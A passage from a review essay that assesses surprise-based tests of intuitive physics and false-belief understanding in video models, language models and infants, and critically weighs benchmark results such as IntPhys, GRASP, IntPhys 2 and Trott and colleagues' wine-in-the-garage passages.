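A model can score above 50 percent on pairs without having learned anything. Even in a V-JEPA network with random weights, the distance between the prediction and the target depends on what is in the video. If the impossible videos in a benchmark tend to contain more movement or contrast, a random network may give them larger errors.

Garrido and colleagues measured this with 20 untrained networks. On IntPhys, these averaged 51 to 52 percent, so the matching had worked. On GRASP, a benchmark designed for judging videos one at a time, they averaged between 54 and 58 percent on the properties where V-JEPA beat them. Their scores on GRASP's test of support (whether an object falls when nothing holds it up) had a standard deviation of over 10 points, so an accuracy of 60 percent there would not be evidence of learning.

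The baseline also exposed a flaw in one of Garrido and colleagues' own experiments. In InfLevel-lab, a benchmark of real filmed scenes, the model needs earlier footage to determine whether a container has been altered, for example whether a cup has lost its bottom. V-JEPA's memory doesn't reach that far back, so the researchers relabelled the videos as if every container were normal. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks, because the videos now labelled impossible were harder to predict regardless of what a model had learned about cups. In those videos, the object comes out at the bottom of the cup and bounces on the table, whereas in the possible ones nothing more happens after it drops in.

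Beating the untrained networks shows that training made a difference, but not that the model learned physics. Training may have made it sensitive to some other difference between the videos that a random network does not detect.

### Where in the picture the error falls

Averaging over the whole picture can hide such a difference, so Xu and Cai also scored the violation alone. They marked its start as the first frame in which the object's outline differs between the two videos, and its location as the area where the outlines differ. The local score averages the error over the marked patches, while the global score averages it over every patch the model predicts from the start of the violation onward.

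In one pair, the local score was +0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169. At the violation, the model's error was larger on the impossible video, but errors elsewhere made its overall error larger on the possible one. This can easily happen when the violation is small. If it covered 5 percent of the patches, an average difference of only −0.021 across the other 95 percent would produce this global score.

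The comparison across 150 pairs described earlier used a V-JEPA model trained on BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. The local score was right on 71 pairs (47 percent) and the global score on 66 (44 percent), neither distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both scores were right on 47 pairs, only the local score on 24 and only the global score on 19, so the two disagreed on 29 percent of pairs. The model was only 10,000 steps into a training run of 83,250. Agreement between the two scores was about 89 percent before training, fell to about 59 percent at step 12,000 and returned to about 89 percent by the end.

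These counts therefore show that the two scores can disagree, but they are weak evidence of how often a global score misleads when a model has learned some physics. Results from better-performing models are more useful for that question. A V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, another set of videos from children's head cameras, got about 80 percent right on continuity with the global score but only 54 percent with the local one, so much of its apparent success came from outside the marked area. For a much larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video, accuracy on continuity rose from about 68 to 73 percent when Xu and Cai used the local score. With an average of 30 pairs for each physical principle, the larger model's difference could easily be chance, but the SAYCam model's is harder to dismiss.

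The local score also has problems. In one IntPhys pair, three of the models had larger errors for the possible video at the place where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest this is because motion is hard to predict and only the possible video had a moving object there, but they have not tested this. V-JEPA's encoder also mixes information between patches, so a violation in one place can legitimately raise the error in another.

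### Physics or appearance?

Even a prediction error at the right place and time may be a response to how the scene looks. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LeWorldModel* by comparing a change of colour with a change of position. LeWorldModel is a small model that predicts the representation of the next frame from the frames so far and the action being taken. The researchers tested it in three simulated environments: a dot moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), a dot pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and a robot arm moving a cube (Cube). Each run had a normal version, a version in which an object abruptly changed colour, and a version in which one or more objects jumped to a random position.

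The jump raised LeWorldModel's surprise significantly in all three environments, while the colour change had a weaker effect that was not significant. LeWorldModel therefore seems more sensitive to physics than to appearance, but finding that only one effect is significant does not establish that the two effects differ. Two other models, PLDM and DINO-WM, responded to both changes in TwoRoom and PushT but did not respond consistently to either in Cube.

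*Two Actions from One State* (2026) divides LeWorldModel's surprise at the jump by its surprise at the colour change, using 100 matched events per environment. The ratio was 2.5 in PushT and 1.9 in Cube, but only 1.3 in TwoRoom, where the model responded to the two changes about equally. The paper's new model reached 7.5 in TwoRoom, so a low ratio there is not inevitable.

However, a colour change is an odd choice for the non-physical case, because real objects don't suddenly change colour and GRASP counts it as a violation when they do. A model that reacts to the change may have learned something true about objects. Altering the appearance from the first frame would be better, so that nothing changes during the video.

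Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, measured prediction error on altered videos in V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. Shifting the colours of whole clips lowered the error on average. In a separate comparison, replacing the clips with a single repeated frame gave a higher average error than the original videos did, even though a still video is the easiest kind to predict. The scoring method in both experiments gave the encoder the frames that were supposed to be predicted, so the results may not carry over to the procedure that Garrido and colleagues used.

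Their main experiment did hide the future frames from the model. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 frames of each video and predicted the other 36. In the videos, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. As in IntPhys, each ending is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. Across 256 variations of the scene, the model's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, both on the platform and over the gap. The paired score therefore had the right sign for the gap but the wrong sign for the platform.

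Within each setting, the two videos share their opening frames, so the model makes one prediction and the tester compares it with both endings. On average, that prediction was closer to the ending in which the sphere fell, even when a platform was in the way. The model would therefore have passed a benchmark made only of the gap scenes. It may have failed to take the platform into account, or its representation may place a stopped sphere further from most predictions. This test used one kind of scene and an unusually long forecast, and V-JEPA 2 may do better on shorter ones.

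## Physical scenes: what the models expect

Before V-JEPA, researchers often built a notion of objects into the models they tested for physical surprise. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns a scene into a rough description of its objects and then predicts probabilistically how they should behave. Smith and colleagues compared its surprise with people's judgments of physical events. PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned its physical expectations from videos but also represented each scene as a set of objects. According to Bordes and colleagues, it relied on masks that outline each object in the picture. Garrido and colleagues accept that models with a hand-built notion of objects can capture people's physical intuitions.

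Building a notion of objects into a model fits the core-knowledge hypothesis in psychology, which holds that humans have innate or very early systems for representing things like objects, space and number. V-JEPA has no built-in notion of an object, so its results are evidence about whether a learner needs one.

### V-JEPA on simple scenes

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that their largest V-JEPA model picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 did little better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that take in video as well as text and reply in text.

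The IntPhys result also held on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 videos for each property. V-JEPA misjudged less than 0.3 percent of pairs for every property. An earlier model that used object masks misjudged 12 to 41 percent, depending on the property, and people recruited online misjudged 12.5 to 30 percent. On single videos, V-JEPA's error rates were 19 to 30 percent and people's were 24 to 38 percent. Both did worse when the violation happened behind a screen.

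To see which properties V-JEPA had learned, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a somewhat smaller version on tutorial videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. These are the properties on which training made a significant difference:

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA (2025) | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity of path | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
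| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity of path | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's results on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures may be due only to the model's short memory. Short memory can't explain the failure on GRASP's solidity test, in which a ball either stops at a wooden obstacle or passes through it.

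V-JEPA is best at detecting violations that involve one object, such as a ball that vanishes, and worst at detecting those that involve one object's effect on another. Garrido and colleagues suggest two possible reasons besides the coarse frame rate: such interactions may be rare in the training videos, and a model may need to act on objects to learn how they interact.

Some of the passes are also weak. A model that scores 62 percent on inertia does significantly better than an untrained network but still gets almost two pairs in five wrong. In 2026, Xu and Cai tested four V-JEPA models on Physical Concepts, the benchmark made for PLATO, and all four scored below 50 percent on inertia.

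### Harder scenes

IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in June 2025, tests object permanence, constancy of shape and structure, continuity and solidity in more realistic scenes. In every violation, something goes out of sight, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. Sometimes this happens because the camera turns away and back. The main set has 1,012 videos, and the labels for another 344 are secret.

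People found the videos easy. Bordes and colleagues showed each participant ten possible videos for practice, then asked for ratings of further videos on a four-point scale from implausible to plausible. The majority verdict of three people was right 96.4 percent of the time. The models' scores were close to chance, and so were those of newer open-weight models that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, questioned about the same videos:

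| Model | Tested | Method | Main set | Secret set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | Surprise, pairs | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 2025 | Surprise, pairs | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 2025 | Surprise, pairs | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | 2025 | Surprise, pairs | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Question, single videos | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Question, single videos | 53.8% | 53.2% |
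| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 2026 | Question, single videos | 50.1% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 2026 | Question, single videos | 49.9% | – |
| InternVL3.5 | 2026 | Question, single videos | 49.9% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 2026 | Question, single videos | 48.0% | – |
| People | 2025 | Ratings, single videos | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even the better scores from 2025 may overstate what the models can do. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run on the main set. They ran each model once on the secret set, with the settings that had worked best before. The secret set contains only 172 pairs, so a model could easily score 56 percent on it by guessing. The 2026 results come from open-weight models, one of them with only 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest closed models of 2026 can do.

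V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys but 54 percent on IntPhys 2, which suggests that what it learned about hidden objects is fragile. Bordes and colleagues think limited memory is an important reason. But the IntPhys 2 scenes are also more cluttered, and the camera often moves. V-JEPA did no better when the camera was fixed, so camera movement cannot be the whole explanation.

A model can also score slightly above V-JEPA 2 without predicting anything about physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (*GEOPHYS*, 2026) used four image encoders trained only on still pictures. Each encoder turns every frame into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how erratically these numbers changed from frame to frame. They chose the more erratic video in each pair as the impossible one. The four encoders scored between 58.8 and 61.7 percent on IntPhys 2. The researchers claim only that violations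 tend to disturb the normal flow of a video, not that the encoders represent physics.

They also report 93.3 percent accuracy when they use the answer of whichever encoder is most confident about each pair. This is hard to reconcile with the four encoders' separate scores of only about 60 percent each. It is also close to 94 percent, the chance that at least one of four coin flips would be right about a pair. The separate scores are therefore safer evidence until someone replicates the combined result.

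### Does a learner need innate knowledge of objects?

Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's success on IntPhys that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. They retrained the model under different conditions to find out what a learner does need.

The choice of training videos strongly affected the results. A model trained only on short clips of hand movements and similar actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance on IntPhys. Clips of activities such as playing basketball gave better results, and tutorial videos gave the best. However, the tutorial collection was much larger, with about 15 years of video against three months for the other two combined. A model trained on only 128 hours of the tutorial videos still got more than 70 percent of pairs right on every property.

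Other choices mattered less. A model with only 115 million parameters scored above 85 percent. Hiding random patches of the video during training, instead of large blocks, lowered the score by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on action recognition. Garrido and colleagues take this to mean that prediction in a learned representation is what matters, whatever the exact training task.

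The 128 hours are less modest than they sound, because the researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the model went through the same videos about 2,000 times. The videos were also tutorials, which adults film and edit to make clear what is happening to the objects, whereas an infant's view is much messier.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, from December 2025, tested a model trained on videos closer to an infant's experience. The researchers trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. The researchers suggest that current models may need other data in addition to visual data, such as a record of the child's own actions.

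However, the comparison models did hardly any better. In the same study, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 percent, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 percent. A benchmark that nearly every model fails cannot show which training videos are better. IntPhys would have been more informative because it is easier and the tutorial model passes it, but the study did not use it.

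Xu and Cai used IntPhys in 2026 to test a V-JEPA model that they trained on the BabyView head-camera videos. Its accuracy around the time of the violation rose only from about 50 percent before training to the mid-fifties at the end. An infant's view may teach the model less than tutorials do, but the amount of training also differed greatly. Counting repeats, the BabyView model trained on about 2.7 million clips, the SAYCam model on fewer than half a million, and Garrido and colleagues' models on about 276 million. Separating the two effects would require training a model on head-camera video for as long as Garrido and colleagues trained theirs.

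The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Garrido and colleagues make. A model with no built-in objects can learn to expect hidden objects to persist, at least in simple scenes and after a lot of training. V-JEPA has not yet learned that solid objects block each other, which infants of four and a half months seem to expect in the rotating-screen experiment. Defenders of core knowledge can point to that gap, but infants also have an advantage unrelated to innate knowledge, because they can touch and move things. Even a model that passed every test would show only that a machine doesn't need innate knowledge, and infants might still have it.

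### Does measuring surprise work better than asking?

In 2025, V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys when tested by its surprise, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56 percent when tested by its answers. The test method may explain some of the gap, but the models also differ. V-JEPA learned only to predict parts of videos, while multimodal language models learn mostly from text. A surprise test can't detect an expectation that a model lacks, and VideoMAEv2 scored only 59 percent on IntPhys even though it was also tested by its surprise.

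On IntPhys 2 the advantage almost disappears. V-JEPA 2 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and V-JEPA 2 had the easier task of comparing two videos. When Bordes and colleagues scored the predictive models on single videos, their results were even closer to chance level.

The way a researcher asks the question can also lower a model's score. Garrido and colleagues showed the multimodal models both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10 to 15 percent of cases, for example by answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted these responses as errors. Bordes and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the wording of the question and that most models did worse when given more frames.

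Many models also tend to call any video plausible. *PhyDetEx* (2025) reports this bias in most of the models it tested and attributes it to a lack of implausible videos in their training data. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision-2 called most events plausible whatever happened in them. This bias can hide a model's sensitivity to impossible events. If a model gives the answer "plausible" a probability of 0.9 for the possible video and 0.8 for the impossible one, it will call both plausible and score 50 percent. Comparing the two probabilities would show that it rated the impossible video lower.

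Garrido and colleagues looked at such probabilities for Qwen2-VL. The model usually gave about 0.5 to each of the two videos, so in this case the probabilities showed no clear preference that the answers had missed. But these are still probabilities of an answer to a question, and the model may have encoded information about the videos that it did not use in answering.

Questions can also make models look better than they are. In Impossible Videos, an earlier benchmark, each multiple-choice question offers one plausible answer and four implausible ones, which biases a model towards an implausible answer even when it has seen no video. To prevent this, *TRAVL* (2025) gave the questions in its new benchmark to language models without the videos, and rewrote the answers whenever the models beat chance.

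Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, come closer to a fair comparison because they tested the same models in two ways. They used nine versions of three open-weight multimodal models, in which a vision encoder processes the video and passes the result to a language model, which writes the answer. They first tested the models' answers on GRASP, and no model was right more than 54 percent of the time on average across the physics scenes. They then trained probes on the output of the vision encoders to tell possible videos from impossible ones. The best probe was 85 percent accurate, and in all nine models the probe on the vision encoder did better than one on the language model's last layer.

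The models could also answer simple questions about similar videos. The largest Qwen 2.5 VL model averaged 99.7 percent on questions about colour, shape and movement. Ballout and colleagues conclude that information about plausibility reaches the models but gets lost between vision and language. Wang and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. They raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on GRASP from 48 to 55 percent by giving it a written description of each video, produced by a Qwen3-VL model.

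Still, the 85 percent comes from a probe trained on labelled GRASP videos, so it is not a surprise score. GRASP contains many variations of only 16 scenes, and the probe may have learned how impossible videos look in those scenes. On IntPhys 2, the probes did no better than the models' answers. Asking also sometimes works on GRASP. The largest InternVL 2.5 model reached 97.7 percent on one scene about support when it described the video before answering. V-JEPA's best GRASP result, 98.1 percent, was also on support.

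Surprise can miss information that a model contains, just as answers can. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. The researchers ran this process backwards on real and computer-generated videos and trained probes on the models' activations along the way. On single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, the best model's probes averaged 81 percent, against 71 percent for probes on a version of V-JEPA 2. But Internò and colleagues report that models from the same three families scored only 50 to 56 percent on another benchmark, LikePhys, when researchers compared the likelihoods the models gave to possible and impossible videos. The benchmarks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but a low surprise score evidently does not prove that a model lacks information about the violation.

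None of these studies collects both a surprise score and an answer from the same model. That would require a model that can predict video and answer questions about it, tested both ways on the same pairs.

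## Social scenes: goals and false beliefs

A person can do something surprising, such as walking past the thing they want, without breaking any law of physics. An observer will be surprised only if they have expectations about the person's goals or beliefs. Psychologists have tested infants for both kinds of expectation.

The evidence on goals goes back to an experiment Woodward published in 1998, in which infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys. The toys then changed places. Infants looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new position. They seem to have expected her to want a particular toy, not just to reach towards a particular spot.

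Beliefs are harder to test, because the observer has to track what someone else believes even when it is false. In the standard test, a child hears a story in which one character hides a toy and leaves, and a second character moves it. When asked where the first character will look for the toy, 4-year-olds typically name the place where she left it, while most 3-year-olds name the place where it is now. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) replaced the story and the question with a surprise test.

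Each of their 56 infants first saw an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reach into that box twice more. In the next scene, the actor acquired a true or a false belief about where the toy was. In the final scene, she reached into either the green box or a yellow one. There were four versions of the middle scene:

| Middle scene | Toy is in | Actor believes it is in | Unexpected reach |
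|---|---|---|---|
| Actor watches, toy stays | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Actor watches toy move to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Toy moves to yellow unseen by actor | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| Actor watches toy move to yellow, then it returns unseen | Green | Yellow | Green |

In all four versions, infants looked longer at the unexpected reach. Together, these results exclude several simple rules that infants might have used to predict the reach. If they had expected the actor to reach for the toy wherever it really was, they would have looked longer at the other reach in the last two versions. If they had expected her to reach into the same box as before, they would have done so in the second and fourth. But each infant saw only one version and one reach, so each average comes from only seven infants.

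The results do fit one simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon prefer an explanation in terms of beliefs for two reasons. The first is their assumption that children are born with a system for interpreting actions through mental states, but that is what their critics dispute. The second, stronger reason is that in other experiments, which they had presented only at conferences, infants predicted where an actor would search even when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues.

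### Replications of the false-belief result

*Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017) reports two surprise tests based on the 2005 design, both with infants of about 18 months. In the first, 43 infants looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when the actor reached where she had left a toy tomato, and 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. In the second, which included changes suggested by Onishi and Baillargeon, 79 infants looked for an average of 18.1 and 16.5 seconds. Neither difference was significant, and both were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Samples of this size should almost certainly have shown an effect as large as the published ones.

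These replications were not exact copies of the original experiment. For example, the actor put the tomato into both boxes during familiarization, whereas the original actor had used only one. Baillargeon and two colleagues blamed such changes for the failure of this and other replications. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues reply that one of the successful studies had also alternated between the boxes. Many of these researchers, including Powell, ran the failed replications, so neither side is neutral. They count 15 publications that tested infants' understanding of false beliefs through surprise, 11 of them by Baillargeon and her former students. Independent attempts have mostly found no effect.

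Even studies that reproduce the looking pattern can cast doubt on what it means. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe an experiment in which a toy crane took the actor's place and infants still looked longer at the same outcomes, although adults did not think the crane had beliefs. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020), a naive actor replaced the original one, and 16-month-olds responded as if the newcomer shared the first actor's belief. Infants may attribute beliefs too widely, or they may follow a simpler rule about where the action will happen.

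Powell and colleagues suggest that infants notice when someone doesn't know where a toy is, without working out where that person thinks it is. Infants would then have no expectation about where the person will reach, so they would look equally long at either reach. This fits the data, but so does the possibility that infants lost track of the events. The surprise tests had no version in which the person knew where the toy was, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

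The largest replication efforts measured where children look before an action rather than how long they look after it. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports preregistered attempts to repeat four influential tests of this kind, only one of which replicated reliably. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance in many laboratories. Where the 703 adults looked depended on whether the agent knew something relevant, but the 521 toddlers' looks did not differ as predicted. This result also weakens Powell and colleagues' suggestion, although the toddlers may have been able to make the distinction and failed to show it in this task. The evidence that infants expect people to pursue goals is therefore much stronger than the evidence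 that they understand false beliefs.

### Infants and machines watch the same animations

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests infants and AI models on short silent animations. The agents, simple shapes without eyes or limbs, move around a grid. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds and three neural networks.

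The goal task closely follows Woodward's experiment. In eight familiarization videos, the agent moves to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to its usual object in the new location. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the usual location, which now holds the other object. The unexpected ending looks more like the familiarization videos, so an observer who responds only to a new path should find the expected ending more surprising.

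About 48 infants completed each of the benchmark's six tasks. Here are the results:

| Task | Ending predicted to surprise | Infants' looking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Agent goes to the other object | Longer, as predicted (p = 0.049) |
| Two agents | The original agent, not a newcomer, goes to a new object | Leaned the other way (p = 0.071) |
| Blocked goal | Agent changes object although its usual one is within reach | No difference (p = 0.89) |
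| Efficient agent | Agent takes a needless detour | Longer, as predicted (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | None, because the agent took detours before | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Tool | Agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No difference (p = 0.85) |

Stojnic and colleagues conclude that infants have a comprehensive understanding of agents as rational and goal-directed. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since infants showed surprise in only two of the five tasks where it was predicted. The goal result only just reaches significance, but it agrees with Woodward's finding and with the researchers' pilot study.

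Two of the neural networks learned to predict an agent's next movement, and the third learned to predict video. All three trained on thousands of videos from the benchmark, in which similar agents do simple things, such as moving to a single object. The surprise score for each ending was the largest prediction error in any frame. For example, the error was at its maximum if a network predicted a move up and to the left but the agent went down and to the right.

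In the goal task, the networks were more surprised when the agent went to its usual object in a new place than when it went to a new object in the usual place. Infants responded the opposite way. The networks' response suggests that they had linked the agent to a location. The video network seemed to succeed on the blocked-goal task, but Stojnic and colleagues suspect it had learned only that barriers block objects and that agents move to objects.

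This comparison provides little evidence about larger models trained on more varied video. The networks saw only a narrow set of training videos, whereas the infants had been watching real people for 11 months. The goal task's design is still useful for testing larger models, because it distinguishes a network that has learned about goals from one that has learned about places.

### False-belief passages and their log odds

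Language models can take a version of the standard false-belief test as text. In one passage that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back wanting the wine, and the passage ends with the unfinished sentence "David thinks the wine is in the". The matched passage is the same except that David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. The next word should be "garage" in the first passage and "fridge" in the second.

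The tester looks up the probability that the model gives each location and calculates the log odds:

L = log₂ (p_start / p_end)

Here p_start and p_end are the probabilities of the original and final locations. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, L is about 1.6 bits. L equals the surprisal of "fridge" minus the surprisal of "garage", so the log odds are a surprise score for a matched pair of endings. A positive value means that David thinking the wine is in the fridge has higher surprisal for the model than David thinking it is in the garage.

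Researchers use the log odds, L, to measure both sensitivity and accuracy. A model is sensitive to what David knows if L is reliably higher when he was away than when he watched. It is accurate if L is positive when he was away and negative when he watched. Suppose L is −1 when he was away and −3 when he watched, perhaps because people often keep wine in the fridge. The model is sensitive to David's knowledge, but it favours "fridge" in both passages and so gets only one right.

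*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on all 192 passages, which consist of 12 stories with 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence describes a thought or an action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the". Because every passage mentions each location twice and the order varies, a model cannot succeed by choosing the more frequent or more recent one.

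Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent. People who each completed one passage were right 82.7 percent of the time. Rewording the passages as questions for the post-trained models raised their average by less than three percentage points and did not improve the best score.

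The figure of 14 out of 41 depends heavily on which models the researchers included, because many were very small and accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, and all seven were sensitive, with accuracies from 57.8 to 73.4 percent. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, so the gap between models and people may have closed since then.

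Both people and models were also more likely to choose the original location when the final sentence said what the character "thinks" than when it described an action, whatever the character knew. The effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that saying someone "thinks" something weakly implies that it is false, because a writer who knew that David was right would be more likely to say that he "knows" where the wine is.

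### How the sensitivity develops

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same passages to copies of models saved during training. The Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed around chance even at 12 billion parameters. Among the OLMo 2 models, which trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens, the one with 1 billion parameters did not improve much either, but those with 7 and 13 billion did, late in training. Success on this task therefore seems to require both a large enough model and a lot of training text.

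For the 13-billion-parameter model, the wording of the final sentence mattered more than what the character knew. The published accuracies, averaged over the saved copies, imply that it favoured the original location in these shares of passages:

| Final sentence | Character was away | Character watched |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a thought ("thinks") | 67.5% | 49.7% |
| Describes an action | 29.5% | 21.9% |

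The character's knowledge changes the share by 18 points in the first row and 8 in the second. The final sentence changes it by 38 points when the character was away and 28 when the character watched. The averages include copies from early in training, so they understate what the finished model can do. Late in training, accuracy rose suddenly on passages where the character was away and the final sentence described an action. At the same moments, it fell on passages where the character watched and the final sentence used "thinks". A general shift towards the original location would produce both changes, so the rise is not clear evidence that the model got better at following what characters know. Post-training later improved accuracy on the away-and-action passages without a similar loss elsewhere.

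Rivière and colleagues also changed the final sentence to ask about the character who moved the object. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage. It leaned further towards the garage when David had a false belief, as though Marta partly shared it. Burnside and colleagues found something similar in infants, who extended one actor's belief to another. In both cases, the results for the original character alone would have seemed to show that the model or the infants understood that character's mind.

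### What David expects and what is true

A model that follows the story should assign a high probability to "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the" and to "fridge" after "At the end of the story, the wine was in the". These predictions don't conflict, because only the second concerns where the wine is. A high probability for "garage" after the first prompt therefore doesn't show that the model takes the wine to be in the garage.

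Rivière and colleagues measured expectations about both the facts of a story and a character's false beliefs about them. As the 13-billion-parameter model trained, its accuracy about where the object was at the start and end of the story generally improved earlier than its accuracy on the false-belief passages, and reached a higher level. This order would be expected if following the facts of a story helps a model follow beliefs about them. However, the model did badly when asked who had put the object in its original place, and tended to name the character who moved it later. A model would seem to need to keep track of what a character did in order to work out what that character believes.

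An infant, too, may be surprised that an actor reaches into the box that holds the toy and still know where the toy is. A social surprise test measures what an observer expects someone to do, so researchers have to test separately what the observer thinks is true. For a language model, even the wording "At the end of the story" only tests what the model thinks is true within the story.

### Do word statistics explain the result?

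Language models learn about beliefs only from text, so any sensitivity they show to beliefs must come from patterns in words. Trott and colleagues use this to test whether exposure to language could explain the same sensitivity in people, and conclude that it could explain part of it. For all 41 models, what the character knew still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's log odds. But the effect of the word "thinks" was about as large in models as in people, so word patterns could be enough to explain it.

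The shortfall in the knowledge effect may reflect a limit of these particular models rather than of text itself. Larger models usually did better, and the study left out the strongest closed models. But the models with about 70 billion parameters scored no higher than the best 13-billion-parameter model, so size alone may not close the gap. All of these models were trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Even if a model matched people perfectly, people could still have acquired the ability in another way.

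A sceptic could also argue that what the models learned from text may have little to do with beliefs. All 12 stories follow the same plot, and the two versions differ in telltale phrases, such as "While David is gone" and "David watches". A model might have learned that when someone leaves the room in a story, that person often ends up looking in the wrong place. The errors about Marta fit this explanation well, since a model that kept track of who saw what should not make them.

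On the other side, the stories balance the order and number of mentions, which rules out the crudest shortcuts. The stories were also new when Trott and colleagues wrote them for the 2023 study, but they have since become public, so more recent models may have been trained on them. The late improvement in the larger OLMo 2 models also counts against the simplest version of the sceptic's case. If a few telltale words were enough, we might expect smaller models, or copies saved earlier in training, to succeed too.

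A better test would let David learn where the wine is without seeing it there. If Marta sends him a message saying that the wine is in the fridge, a model that tracks his beliefs should give "fridge" a higher probability, even though he was away when she moved it. Onishi and Baillargeon used the same reasoning when they cited infants' predictions about an actor who had to infer where the toy was. The test works for both models and infants because a rule based on where people last saw an object gives the wrong answer once they have learned its location another way.

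## Surprisal in text, and what else it picks up

The log odds of "garage" versus "fridge" in the false-belief passages are the difference between the two words' surprisals, and researchers score most matched pairs of text this way. But surprisal also depends on other things, such as how common a word is and whether it suits the topic, and these can hide a violation or be mistaken for one.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

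The tester chooses a critical word that fits the expectation in one text and breaks it in the other. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) used verbs in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. For example, "served" is natural after "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress" but odd after "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer", because customers don't usually serve waitresses. If a model gave "served" a probability of 1/8 in the natural sentence and 1/32 in the odd one, the surprisals would be 3 and 5 bits, and the score would be the difference between them, 2 bits.

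The critical word is the same in both sentences, so neither its length nor its frequency can affect the score. The France example kept the context and changed the word, so differences in length and frequency could affect the result.

The models Lee and colleagues tested, all small by current standards, showed only weak surprisal effects on these swapped sentences, and the smallest GPT-2 model showed none. The effects were larger when a noun was replaced with a different one, as when an author hires "readers" instead of an "illustrator". The models seemed to rely more on which words go together than on who does what to whom.

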